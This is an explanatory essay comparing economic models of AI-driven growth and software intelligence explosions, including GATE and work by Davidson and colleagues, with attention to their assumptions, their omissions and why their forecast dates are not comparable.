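At the default value, raising the share of tasks automated from 10% to 30% nearly doubles the ceiling. Growth will be very fast if that happens within a few years, but the same doubling spread over 30 years adds only about 2% a year. Growth above 20% with less than a third of tasks automated therefore results mostly from how quickly the planner's spending advances automation. Epoch AI reports that even much stronger complementarity usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration in the first five years, which makes sense if spending stays that high.

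Adjustment costs are supposed to restrain that spending. They represent the extra expense of expanding chip factories and supply chains in a hurry. If a year's purchases equal a share $g$ of the existing stock of compute, the average cost relative to the normal price is

$$\frac{(1 + a g)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi\, a\, g},$$

where $a$ is two years by default and $\chi$ is 4. Buying as much compute in a year as already exists would then cost ten times the normal price. With $\chi$ at 3 it would cost 4.3 times as much, and with $\chi$ at 5 it would cost 24 times as much.

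The model's default price penalty for expanding the chip stock quickly looks too steep for the present industry. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, allowing for chips that wear out, the formula implies that buyers should have been paying about 20 times the normal price. But the model's normal price is already based on what Nvidia's chips cost during this boom. A smaller penalty would let the same money buy far more compute, making the early years of the simulation even more dramatic.

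Epoch AI also added three optional restraints. The first makes research look less rewarding to the planner, to represent benefits that go to other companies. The second makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and the third stops workers from moving to new tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still exceeds 30% around full automation. Epoch AI found that the first restraint barely changed initial investment. Uncertainty reduced it substantially, but the planner still invested about 15% of world output when it thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never get past 30% of tasks.

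This result is evidence that none of these frictions alone explains the gap with reality. It's weaker evidence that rapid growth is likely, because all the versions share the assumption that enough compute will automate everything.

### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include data, so a shortage of good training examples can't delay automation in the simulation. *GATE* acknowledges that its timelines may be too optimistic for this reason, especially for physical work, where data are expensive to collect. The model also assumes that software alone can replace people at every task. Replacing a plumber would take a robot, and the simulation leaves out the cost of building one.

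Some training steps have to happen one after another, however many chips a lab owns. The same paper cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) that this could severely limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ calculations. Full automation would need a training run of about $10^{30}$ calculations even if algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient (the default limit in the model's parameter table) and models made the greatest possible use of extra running time. The model's default path therefore passes through the range where the estimate places this constraint.

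Other omissions make the model's growth predictions too low. General productivity ($Z$) stays constant, so AI never helps to invent a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Including such progress would often produce growth that becomes infinite in finite time, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Without it, models of this kind usually predict that growth levels off once AI can do everything. (Epoch AI uses "explosive" for any growth above 30% a year, not just growth that becomes infinite.) The model is least reliable after full automation, when its planner stops training new models as if AI could do nothing useful beyond what people can already do.

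The model also has no competing companies, wages or interest rates, and no new kinds of work appear. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and recommends using them to understand the general dynamics. It warns that the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

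### A sudden jump in automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues used a simpler simulation in their 2026 paper. The share of research and production that AI does jumps to a chosen level, and the equations then give the paths of software, chips, general productivity and output, and the date on which these reach infinity. Compute doesn't determine what AI can do, and nobody in the simulation chooses how much to invest.

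The table shows how long that takes. The third column gives the sum from the explosion condition, which has to exceed one.

| Software research done by AI | Other research and production done by AI | Sum in the explosion condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | About 9 |

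(The paper's text swaps the last two dates, but the caption of its figure gives them in this order, and more automation shouldn't make the explosion later.)

Going from 80% to 100% automation of software research brings the singularity forward by ten years, although it adds only 0.2 to the sum. The last row has the highest sum but not the earliest date. Two-thirds of that sum comes from chip research, while in the first row three-quarters comes from software research. The timing probably differs because software starts out improving much faster than chips or general productivity, so a loop that runs mainly through software gets going sooner.

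Part of software's speed in the simulation comes from assuming that the number of software researchers grows by 110% a year. Starting from the 50,000 AI researchers that *GATE* assumes, sixteen years of such growth would produce about 7 billion, twice the world's labour force. The assumption doesn't affect the six-year result much, because AI is doing all the software research in that case. It matters a great deal when AI does only 15%, because people still do the other 85% and, with returns to research of 1, hiring alone would keep algorithms improving by almost 90% a year. Without this growth in researchers, the explosion would still happen, since the sum is above one, but it would come later.

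The simulation also uses fixed investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. The higher rate is well above the world's gross saving rate, which *GATE* puts at about 27%. In this model, a lower rate would delay explosive growth but wouldn't change whether it happens.

Finally, the simulation has no bottlenecks. Tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, and technology has no upper limit. All of these assumptions shorten the path, so six years is best read as a fast case that assumes AI has already taken over all software research.

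### How much room software has to improve

A limit on technology turns an explosion into a burst, and the size of the burst then matters as much as its start. The last factor in the *GATE* equation for algorithms has this effect. Suppose AI does all the research and, without a limit, the core loop would have a constant total elasticity above one, so progress would speed up forever. The table compares the highest growth rate that algorithms reach with their growth rate at the start. It uses three limits, which are the lowest, default and highest values for software in the model's parameter table.

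| Most that algorithms can improve | Peak with a total elasticity of 1.2 | Peak with a total elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 (growth slows from the start) | 1.3 |
| 10,000 times | 1.3 | 8 |
| 100 million times | 4 | 400 |

A loop can be well above the threshold and still produce hardly any acceleration if algorithms are already fairly close to their limit. Nobody knows how close they are. *GATE* gives two defaults for how much they can still improve, a factor of 10,000 in its parameter table and 100,000 in the accompanying explanation, and calls the figure highly speculative. One of its arguments is that algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, so another four seem reasonable. Another, from Davidson's 2023 report, is that a person may perform about $10^{24}$ calculations by the age of 30, which is 12 orders of magnitude less than Davidson's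 estimate for training an AI that can do all cognitive work.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) build their analysis around such a limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their simulation begins when AI can do all AI research. It draws random values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limit, then calculates how much progress follows if compute stays fixed. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

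A year of AI progress here means a year at recent rates, from compute and algorithms together. Effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, so three years of progress is roughly a 2,500-fold improvement, and ten years would be more than 11 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would have to supply all of that improvement. A 10,000-fold limit on gains in algorithmic efficiency therefore allows only about three and a half years of progress, and even the highest limit in *GATE* allows only about seven. The chance of a very large burst depends on whether algorithms can eventually become far more efficient than *GATE* allows.

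Davidson and Houlden based the range for that distance largely on interviews about how, and how much, software might improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, and had others review the answers. In a reply to readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty is much larger than their simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include limits much closer to today's algorithms, which would make small bursts more likely too. The 20% figure is probably their least secure result, because it depends most on the far end of the range.

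### Why the dates can't be compared

The models that give three years, six years and 2027 use different starting points and endpoints, so these figures are not rival forecasts of the same event.

| Model | When the clock starts | What the modeller fixes in advance | What the date or duration refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 report | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks (for the three-year estimate) | Compute needed to automate tasks, and rules for spending | AI can do all cognitive tasks |
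| *GATE* | 2025 | Compute needed to automate tasks | Growth or automation in a given year |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI's share of the work jumps | That share, and investment | Output and technology reach infinity |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | Initial speed-up, returns and limit | A given number of years of progress is complete |

Only *GATE* and Davidson's 2023 report give calendar dates, and both get them from an assumed link between compute and automation. The simulation behind the six-year result assumes that AI does all software research, so dating that result would require a forecast of when this will happen. Adding six years to today's date would be a mistake, because Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate puts the core loop at little more than half the strength it needs to sustain acceleration.

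Some models treat even the date of full automation as an input. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes one by Korinek and Suh (2024), in which growth rises to about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years. If it takes five years, output doubles every four years, a growth rate of about 19% a year. The Anthropic Institute scenarios likewise assume how much work AI will do by 2030 and calculate the effect on GDP. These models can show how automation at a given pace would affect the economy, but they provide no evidence about the pace.

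Rapid software progress and rapid GDP growth can also come in either order. Software could advance by ten years' worth of progress in one year while GDP barely grew, if the new systems were mainly good at AI research or companies were slow to use them. In *GATE*, GDP growth could pass 20% a year without any burst of software progress, because the planner had bought so many chips.
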